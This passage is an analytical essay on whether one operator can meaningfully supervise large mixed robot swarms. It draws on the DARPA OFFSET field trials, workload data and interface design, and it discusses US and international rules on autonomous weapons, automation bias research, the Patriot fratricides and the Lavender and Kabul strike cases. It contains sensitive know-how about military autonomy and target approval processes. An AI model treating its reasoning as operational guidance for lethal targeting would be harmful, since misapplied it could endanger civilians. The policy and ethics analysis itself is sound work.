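About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate their stress, their fatigue and each part of their workload from 1 to 7. Overall workload averaged 33 on a 100-point scale, or about 3 out of 7. The software's average was 47. The highest average rating for a shift was 44, on 16 November, when the commander rated stress at 7 shortly before the start.

The ratings did not cover some of the worst moments. On 17 November, the experimenter did not collect the rating due at 12:40 because of a distraction, and the longest overload began four minutes later. No rating was taken while the drones were crashing and the commander could not recall them.

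The commander's workload ratings also didn't match the software's estimates of which shifts were hard. The shift with the highest average estimate and the largest share of overload took place in a hotel conference room with 26 virtual robots, after rain had kept the team indoors. The commander's ratings for that shift were the lowest of any shift. Across all 12 shifts, the correlation between the average ratings and the average estimates was about −0.1, so they were almost unrelated.

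This makes the exact figure of 3 per cent hard to rely on. It does not prove the software wrong, because the data cover few shifts and only two people, and people can misjudge their own workload. Adams and colleagues put more emphasis on changes within a shift, and their minute-by-minute records show the estimates rising when the commander had more to do.

In the debriefing, one commander said they felt "red lined" when they had to keep choosing robots by hand. They had to do this because the software that normally chose them would mix real and virtual robots, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people nearby. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about sending orders when the robots' displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date. The other commander did not think overload had affected their performance but was physically tired near the end of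 shifts longer than three hours.

In the interview with Oregon State University, Adams said neither commander had felt unable to continue. This is a low standard, because an operator can keep giving orders after losing track of part of the swarm. Nobody paused the mission to test what the commanders knew, as researchers do in simulators. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but not how many tags the swarm missed or how many orders were mistaken.

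### How many robots one commander ran

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. Oregon State University made the same claim in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. The table below gives the number of robots listed for the hotel shift and for each mock-town shift with workload data. The percentages come from the study's counts of overload.

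| Shift in November 2021 | Real robots listed | Virtual robots | Commander | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 0 | 26 | First | 9.5% |
| 12th | 55 | 25 | Second | 3.3% |
| 13th | 74 | 20 | First | 2.2% |
| 14th | 93 | Up to 118 | First | 0.5% |
| 16th | 91 | 30 | Second | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 118, later 81 | Up to 125 | Second | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | First | 0% |
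| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | Second | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 | 50 | Both | 0% (first only) |

Only the noon shift on 17 November had more than 100 real robots listed for a single commander, and that swarm of 118 never launched. The network kept failing for the first hour and a half, during which the commander directed virtual robots, at one point more than 100 of them. The team then launched from a reduced list of 81 real and 30 virtual robots. The total of 93 for 14 November is also doubtful, because the 8 ground robots and 78 drones listed for that shift add up to 86.

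The clearest case of one commander controlling a large swarm of real robots was the exercise on 16 November. In the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 of the 91 real robots, many of them more than once. After the visitors had left, the team added 30 virtual robots, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, of which at least 73 must have been real. The number active at any moment was probably lower, because batteries ran down and hostile tags quickly put many robots out of action.

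Virtual robots are still useful for testing the interface, since the commander gives them orders in the same way as physical ones. But they could not block each other, and they carried out their orders automatically, so they were a better test of how many robots a person could give orders to than of how many failures a person could handle.

Other published totals are higher. Popular Science and C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* report 130 real and 30 simulated robots under one operator. Walker and colleagues report up to 226. Adams and colleagues' list has no single-commander shift with either total. Walker and colleagues consider the number of robots with tasks more important than the total, and they note that some idle robots had faults, unknown to the commander, that would have kept them from taking orders.

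Both commanders shared control of CCAST's largest real swarm, the 140 robots on the afternoon of 18 November. They divided their part of the town into east and west and warned each other before acting near the boundary. The first commander found the work easier than usual, and the software never classed them as overloaded. But network failures often left them waiting, which also lowered the software's workload estimates. The second commander, who launched the mission plan, found the shift harder because of the extra talking and having to work out whose orders had caused what. The researchers did not collect workload data for the second commander, so the zero in the table applies only to the first.

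Taranta and colleagues on the Northrop Grumman team report that one user controlled 174 real robots at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A separate account from the same team describes normal operation with about 60 robots and stress tests with close to 100. The two reports may refer to different runs, and neither includes workload measurements.

### The people around the commander

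CCAST's single commander gave all the orders sent through the interface, but other people helped run the swarm. Team members laid out the robots, changed batteries and watched for drones flying dangerously. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that hostile tags had put out of action. Another ran the dispatcher from elsewhere in the command centre. A team member also told the commander which mission plans and tactics to issue, so the commander did not make all the tactical decisions alone.

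This help required talking to other people, which both commanders said added to their workload. One found it especially hard when a colleague switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. The other described having to turn their attention away from the virtual town, understand the request and then immerse themselves again.

The Northrop Grumman team divided this work among its five roles, and reports that one person controlled its swarm refer only to the operator. The operator did not have to plan the mission and could ask the health engineer to investigate a faulty robot.

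A swarm in combat would not need all of these people. Taranta and colleagues say the field officer was needed partly because of the exercise's safety rules and the short battery life of its cheap robots, and they expect swarms to need fewer support staff as the technology improves. But robots will still break down and need charging, and the health engineer could have more work if an enemy jams or shoots at the swarm.

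The commanders were also far from typical soldiers, because both had worked on the project since 2017. Adams and colleagues explain that the size of the swarm, the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology required a team member in the role. This was sensible for a first test, but it doesn't show how much training a soldier would need to perform as well. The developers could also fix problems as they arose, and one did so when the interface stopped displaying a tactic.

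### Easier than combat, but harder than a laboratory

The printed tags simplified the swarm's hardest task, interpreting camera images. Once a camera had read a tag correctly, a lookup table identified the object, whereas real fighters hide and do not carry tags. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing real people and objects could produce more false identifications, which might increase the commander's workload. They defend the tags as a way to concentrate on building a large swarm.

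Each commander worked on the second floor of a concrete-block building, out of sight of the robots and in no danger. The room was often colder than outside, so commanders kept their hand controllers inside their clothes or beside hand warmers before a shift. Even so, they could give the swarm their full visual attention, which a soldier in the street cannot do.

The exercise was harder than a laboratory study in other ways. The team worked an average of 13.5 hours a day on site, seven days a week, and shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. Networks failed, robots crashed and the mission changed. In the interview, Adams called the results "the first step" towards the further data that such systems will need.

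### Drawing orders on a map and in the air

The Northrop Grumman team tried two interfaces that a soldier could carry more easily than a virtual-reality station. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes their use at Fort Campbell and at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State in 2020.

In the first interface, the operator drew symbols on a map with a pen or mouse. Software matched each drawing to a tactic and replaced it with an icon, which the operator could move or adjust before sending the order. The operator could draw a line between two icons to have the swarm carry out one tactic after the other, or a loop around some robots to limit the order to them. The icons turned blue for tactics in progress, green for success and red for failure. Shading on the map showed places the robots had not visited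 recently.

The second interface used augmented-reality glasses that showed the robots' positions over the real view, including those of robots behind buildings. The wearer could draw a symbol in the air towards a building, or select the building with a pinching gesture and name a tactic aloud. The wearer could also use the right hand to mark forbidden areas on a virtual map attached to the left.

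During normal runs, one researcher used the map from a tower and another used the glasses on the ground. In one case, the glasses user saw from the virtual map that the robots had not covered a building properly, and drew an "S" over it to send idle robots there. Williamson and colleagues report that the map user could still direct the swarm when the team launched up to 100 robots together. But they did not measure workload, so their conclusion that the map required "minimal cognitive load" is based on their own observations and users' comments.

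About 45 guests, including soldiers, briefly tried the interfaces across the two exercises. They liked seeing robots behind buildings and quickly understood the state of the mission, but they had more trouble giving orders. The software was trained on the regular operators' drawings and often misread other people's, and several guests asked for a button instead. One person drew in the wrong place and put a tactic at their own feet. People who talked with their hands could also trigger commands by accident, and sunlight made the displays hard to read.

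Williamson and colleagues reply that a real operator would first record their own drawings, and that buttons for every command would clutter the screen. Recording would probably reduce the errors, but they did not test this with the guests. The recordings would be less useful if a wounded operator had to hand the swarm over to someone else.

The glasses came closer to a soldier's situation than CCAST's headset because the wearer could walk around the town and see the surroundings. But the wearer was a researcher with no enemy to watch for, and the virtual map took both hands to use, so a soldier could not have held a rifle while using it.

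## Whether one person's approval is meaningful human control

Even when a person must approve each strike, they may do so without judging the target. One operator's approval can amount to real control if strikes are few, the information is good and refusing is easy. These conditions are hardest to meet in street fighting, where armies want soldiers to use mixed swarms.

### What makes control meaningful

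Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted a stricter standard than keeping a person in the loop, because somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on also counts as being in the loop. Definitions differ, but most require the person to understand the weapon and the situation, to have time to decide and to be able to stop the attack. Most also require somebody to be answerable for the result.

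In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on the ground. The system includes the people and procedures as well as the machines. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a machine-gun position but would call off the attack if a child entered the room. If a child enters and the swarm attacks anyway, the system has failed to track the commander's reasons, even if somebody approved the strike a minute earlier.

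The other condition, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to recognize that others may rightly blame them for its effects. An operator who never learned that the software mistakes camera tripods for rocket launchers does not meet this condition, even if they are willing to take the blame.

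Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A missile that attacks only one kind of warship, in an empty stretch of sea, may track its commander's reasons very well even though nobody approves the final shot. A strike that someone has approved can still fail both conditions. The account is less helpful when human reasons conflict, for example when a soldier under fire wants a house destroyed and the commander wants it left standing. It also gives no threshold for how closely a system must track those reasons.

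### The American standard

The United States avoids the word "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is easier to meet than one requiring control, because a commander can exercise judgment before a launch and have no control afterwards.

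*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither the 2023 directive nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what level of human judgement is appropriate. The vagueness is partly deliberate. The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level would suit every weapon, which is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship cannot wait as long for a human decision as a robot outside a house can. But the vagueness leaves the operator of a swarm without a minimum level of judgement to meet.

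The directive's definitions are more precise:

| Type of weapon | Definition | Example in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A ground robot finds an armed person and waits for permission to fire |
| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated | Drones attack any tank they find in a valley |
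| Operator-supervised autonomous (a kind of autonomous weapon) | Works in the same way, but the operator can step in and end the attack | Each strike goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it |

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The operator can therefore approve an attack on a whole formation with one decision, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

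Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. A weapon with only semi-autonomous modes does not need this review. A developer can therefore exempt a swarm from review by adding a confirmation step and removing any mode that works without it, however little time the operator has to look at each target.

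Other parts of the directive address the quality of the decision. The interface must show operators the status of the system and help them make "informed and appropriate decisions". The requirement for informed decisions would be hard to meet with a thumb stick and no display. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from the operator.

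The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the categories, because people routinely confuse them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, asking to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other machines. That extension matters for swarms because, if a central dispatcher picks the target and sends a drone to it, the drone may do nothing more autonomous than fly to a set of coordinates.

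Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a framework that would require human supervision, a way to intervene, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets. Investigators could use those records to see what an operator saw before approving a strike, which nobody outside the armies can do now. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that a bill before Congress does not detail what human judgement would look like.

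### China, the Red Cross and the UN talks

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that are lethal, work without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to qualify, as China's paper seems to require, any weapon with a working stop button would fall outside the ban. The manufacturer's claim that the robot wolves wait for permission to fire therefore describes much tighter human control than China has asked of other countries.

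The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed much stricter rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on the duration, area and scale of their operation, and on their use near civilians. Human supervisors would have to be able to step in and switch them off.

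The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The ban would cover a robot that attacks armed people in an area a soldier approved earlier, but not one that proposes a person as a target and waits for the soldier's decision. An army would therefore have a strong reason to add a confirmation button to every robot that attacks people, and a court would have to decide whether the person pressing it had made a real decision.

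Other governments use their own wording. Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Britain, for example, asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". International forums have not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

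States have tried to agree on common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. By September 2026, diplomats doubted that the talks would succeed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The treaty's review conference met in Geneva that November, but the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

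*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone from the text.

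Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Meanwhile, each army decides for itself, within the existing laws of war, how much an operator must know before approving a strike.

### The argument against a single operator

Critics of single-operator control can put their case in four steps:

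1. A lawful attack requires an informed judgement about the target and about the likely harm to civilians.
2. The more robots one person supervises, the less attention that person can give to each strike.
3. People who have too little attention to spare accept what the software proposes.
4. When one person supervises many armed robots, the software therefore chooses the targets in practice, and the approval is a formality.

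The legal step is sound, but it leaves open who has to make the judgement and when. The main treaty, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts much of this as binding. These duties require somebody to keep paying attention while the attack can still be called off, but they don't require a fresh decision for each shot.

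The claim about attention is true only if more robots mean more decisions. An operator whose hundred robots only map a town has no strikes to judge. But if 96 drones each propose a target every half-hour, as in the earlier example, the operator has less than 19 seconds to judge each target, even with nothing else to do.

Whether people under such pressure really accept what the software proposes is a question for experiments, and the argument depends heavily on the answer.

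### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the gauges of a simple simulated aircraft. Some also had a computer that announced nearly all important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although they knew the gauges were always right.

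These students had the correct information and enough time to read it, but a soldier who approves a strike may have neither. Mary Cummings applied this research to military systems in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that once a computer has offered an answer, people tend to ignore evidence against it or stop looking for any, and that time pressure makes this worse. Her later four-drone simulation with Mitchell showed something similar, when participants worked on the software's suggested schedule and lost track of the drones.

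Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment on a military decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). (Horowitz was a Pentagon official tasked with updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, according to NOTUS.) About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

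Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that gives its operators a short introduction to a swarm could therefore lead them to trust it too much. Training them to judge it well might take much longer.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no robots to supervise. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a confirmation request, by contrast, the software names the target first and the operator then decides whether to object. An interface could copy the experiment by showing the picture without a label and having the operator identify what it contains. This would be a better check on the software but would take longer.

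In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described approving names from a desk, spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong. At that pace one person could approve 180 names an hour, and about 18 would be mistakes if the check caught none.

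The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. If their account is accurate, the people approving targets were not under fire, but their superiors pressed them for more targets, and a better interface would not have removed that pressure.

An operator who approves 98 per cent of proposals may be approving them without checking, or the software may be right 98 per cent of the time, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, so they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays to see who notices. An army could do the same in exercises by planting false targets among the proposals and counting how many the operator rejects. OFFSET could not provide this evidence because it used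 printed tags as targets and the commander had no images to judge.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air-defence system that identifies incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and can fire automatically or after its crew approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats, not spotting false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace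 that might have corrected the error. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. By then the Army had tightened its procedures, and crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person acted. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" in order to prepare for a possible attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer's order had released the missiles, although the officer had not intended to fire them.

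The Tornado crew approved a mistaken target, while the second crew did not understand what their own action would do. A soldier controlling a swarm could make either error. For example, the soldier might not know whether "Confirm" allows the robot to fire once, to keep firing until the target is gone, or to be joined by other robots.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a mass missile attack, but over Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. At that ratio, software that mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will raise about as many false alarms as correct ones, and a crew trained to trust it will eventually fire on friendly aircraft.

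Each of these trained crews was responding to one apparent threat with one weapon system, so the number of robots was not the problem. This makes the cases more worrying for a lone operator with a hundred drones, but it also means they cannot show how errors increase with the size of a swarm. Two shootings among 41,000 flights also do not show how often crews correctly overruled the software.

Human judgement is also not always better than the machine's. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack.

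### Approving a mission instead of each shot

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that commanders have never approved every shot. An article in War on the Rocks, a US website on defence, argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. On this view, people exercise judgement when they authorize force, before the weapon is on its way. An artillery officer approves a barrage rather than each shell, and a platoon commander orders an assault without approving each soldier's shots.

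The comparison with artillery holds only for narrow orders. Shells land near the place the officer chose, so judging the place largely means judging the target. A swarm ordered to attack enemy fighters anywhere in a district selects its own targets. Soldiers given that order do too, but each of them can notice a child and hold fire, and unlike a swarm, they can later be held to account in court. If an operator sends three drones to attack a trench that scouts have already identified, as Swarmer's users might do, approving the mission covers nearly every important decision, but it covers much less if the drones have to find the trench first.

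Limits on area, time and type of target can close part of this gap, and both the American directive and the Red Cross rely on them. Suppose a swarm has permission to destroy armoured vehicles. Its software recognizes 90 per cent of them and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. These figures are invented, but the effect is general:

| Area approved | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Expected correct strikes | Expected strikes on civilians | Share of strikes that hit civilians |
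|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open valley | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Edge of a town | 5 | 200 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |

The software is the same in both rows. The commander who chooses the valley does more to protect civilians than most operators could by checking pictures. Limits also keep working when jamming cuts the link and requests for confirmation can't reach the operator.

Permission given in advance depends on the commander knowing what is in the area, and this knowledge goes out of date. A permission that was sound at noon may be reckless at 12:30 if a column of refugees has entered the valley. A short time limit helps, as does requiring the swarm to request permission again if it counts more vehicles than expected.

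Limits on target type work well for tanks, radars and warships, which few civilians own and which look much the same whatever their crews intend. They work badly for people, because a fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been one. When Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian machines in July 2025, remote operators were guiding the robots and could respond. A swarm acting on an approval from half an hour earlier would have had to recognize the surrender by itself. This reply is therefore weakest for infantry swarms that search houses, since they will mostly meet people.

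### Many robots, few strikes

A better defence of the single operator is that supervising many robots need not mean approving many strikes. Suppose that 95 of 100 robots are unarmed and the swarm proposes two strikes an hour. The operator could spend three minutes on each proposal and use only a tenth of the hour. We could then infer almost nothing about the quality of the approvals from the number of robots.

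The argument's arithmetic is correct and gives designers a good reason to keep most robots unarmed, but it doesn't account for timing. Strike requests tend to come when the swarm has met the enemy, which is also when robots go missing and messages pile up. The software estimated that the commanders at Fort Campbell were overloaded only about 3 per cent of the time, but strike requests could fall within those minutes. An operator who has spent half an hour on stuck robots also has to find out what is happening around the target before judging it. When requests are rare, people may be slow to notice them.

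Having someone else approve strikes would solve much of this. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small attack drone in the war in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack and does not have to fly anything. An army could keep one operator for the whole swarm and send strike requests to a second person, but it would save less manpower, and the second person would need a reliable link.

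### Who answers for a mistake

A soldier who approves a strike on civilians by honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give, and for crimes by their troops that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. The state is always responsible for unlawful acts by its forces. A badly designed approval process can therefore lead to civilian deaths without any individual being guilty of a crime.

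Confirmation buttons can also distort responsibility for a strike. Cummings warned in 2006 that an automated system may act as a "moral buffer", letting people feel that the machine made the decision. Madeleine Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The same button can have both effects, so a soldier may feel less responsible before the strike but take most of the blame afterwards.

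Under the tracing condition, if the person who pressed the button could not have known what they were approving, an investigation should look for the person who understood the system and decided to use it that way. This may be the officer who set a target of 180 approvals an hour, or the official who accepted an interface without a picture.

### Three approvals compared

The value of an approval depends on its circumstances. Here are three invented ones:

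| | One vehicle on clear video | A batch of ten vehicles | A thumb stick under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator knows | Four minutes of live video show a pick-up with a mounted machine gun and nobody else nearby | Ten small pictures, each with a label and a position | A voice in the ear says "armed person, upper window" |
| Time to decide | Two minutes | One minute for all ten | About two seconds |
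| How to refuse | Reject the target or ask for another view | Reject the whole batch or open the pictures one by one | Do nothing |

An operator approving a strike on a single vehicle can notice a passenger climbing out, wait for the vehicle to leave a village, or refuse the strike and lose only the target. If the operator also knows the weapon's effects, the approval meets both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control about as well as approval of any strike from a distance can. The operator should answer for ignoring something visible on the screen, and the commander for the rules about what counts as a target.

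A person can have meaningful control over a strike and still make a terrible mistake in approving it, because even clear video does not show who somebody is. On 29 August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. The military mistook the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a member of Islamic State, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, in a strike. An Air Force review found that confirmation bias had contributed, as people took each new thing they saw as support for what they already believed. It found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. That crew had far more time and help than a soldier with a swarm would have.

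An operator with one minute to check ten pictures has six seconds for each. If each label has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the batch has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error. An operator who catches half the errors reduces this to 22 per cent. The errors may also be connected. If the software has mistaken a convoy of aid lorries for army lorries, all ten labels are wrong for the same reason.

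The number of judgements an approval requires depends on where the vehicles are. Ten tanks in a column on an empty road may need only one, and the American directive would treat them as a specific target group. Ten vehicles in ten different streets need ten judgements about who is nearby, and a one-minute limit leaves six seconds for each, which is not enough. The design of the screen also affects whether the operator can refuse. With a single "approve all" button, rejecting one doubtful lorry means losing nine good targets. If the operator has to tick a box for each target, they can leave out the lorry and still approve the other nine. Whoever chose the button and set the time limit should share responsibility for an error with the operator who pressed the button.

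A soldier under fire behind a wall has no free hand and no safe moment to look at a screen. A robot across the street reports an armed person and asks for permission to fire. The soldier can refuse by doing nothing, but may expect to die as a result. The soldier may also approve by accident if the rifle hits the wall and the control stick on it clicks.

A decision made in such conditions can still be meaningful. If the soldier sees muzzle flashes in the window and fires a rifle at it, most people would call that a lawful act of self-defence and would not expect the soldier to watch four minutes of video first. The soldier has seen the threat and aimed the weapon. When the soldier approves a shot with the thumb stick, the robot has detected the threat and aimed, and the soldier does not know whether it is aimed at the same window or whether a family is in the room behind it.

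The approval would be more meaningful if the soldier chose the target. The soldier could mark the window with a laser on the rifle, and the robot would fire only at that spot. This would make the decision close to an ordinary rifle shot. It does not work if the armed person is at the back of the house, where only the robot can see, because the soldier's approval then adds almost nothing to the robot's assessment. An army that wants to use the robot there should treat it as an autonomous weapon, with the limits and senior review that this requires, and the officers who approve its use should be accountable for what the soldier could not have known.
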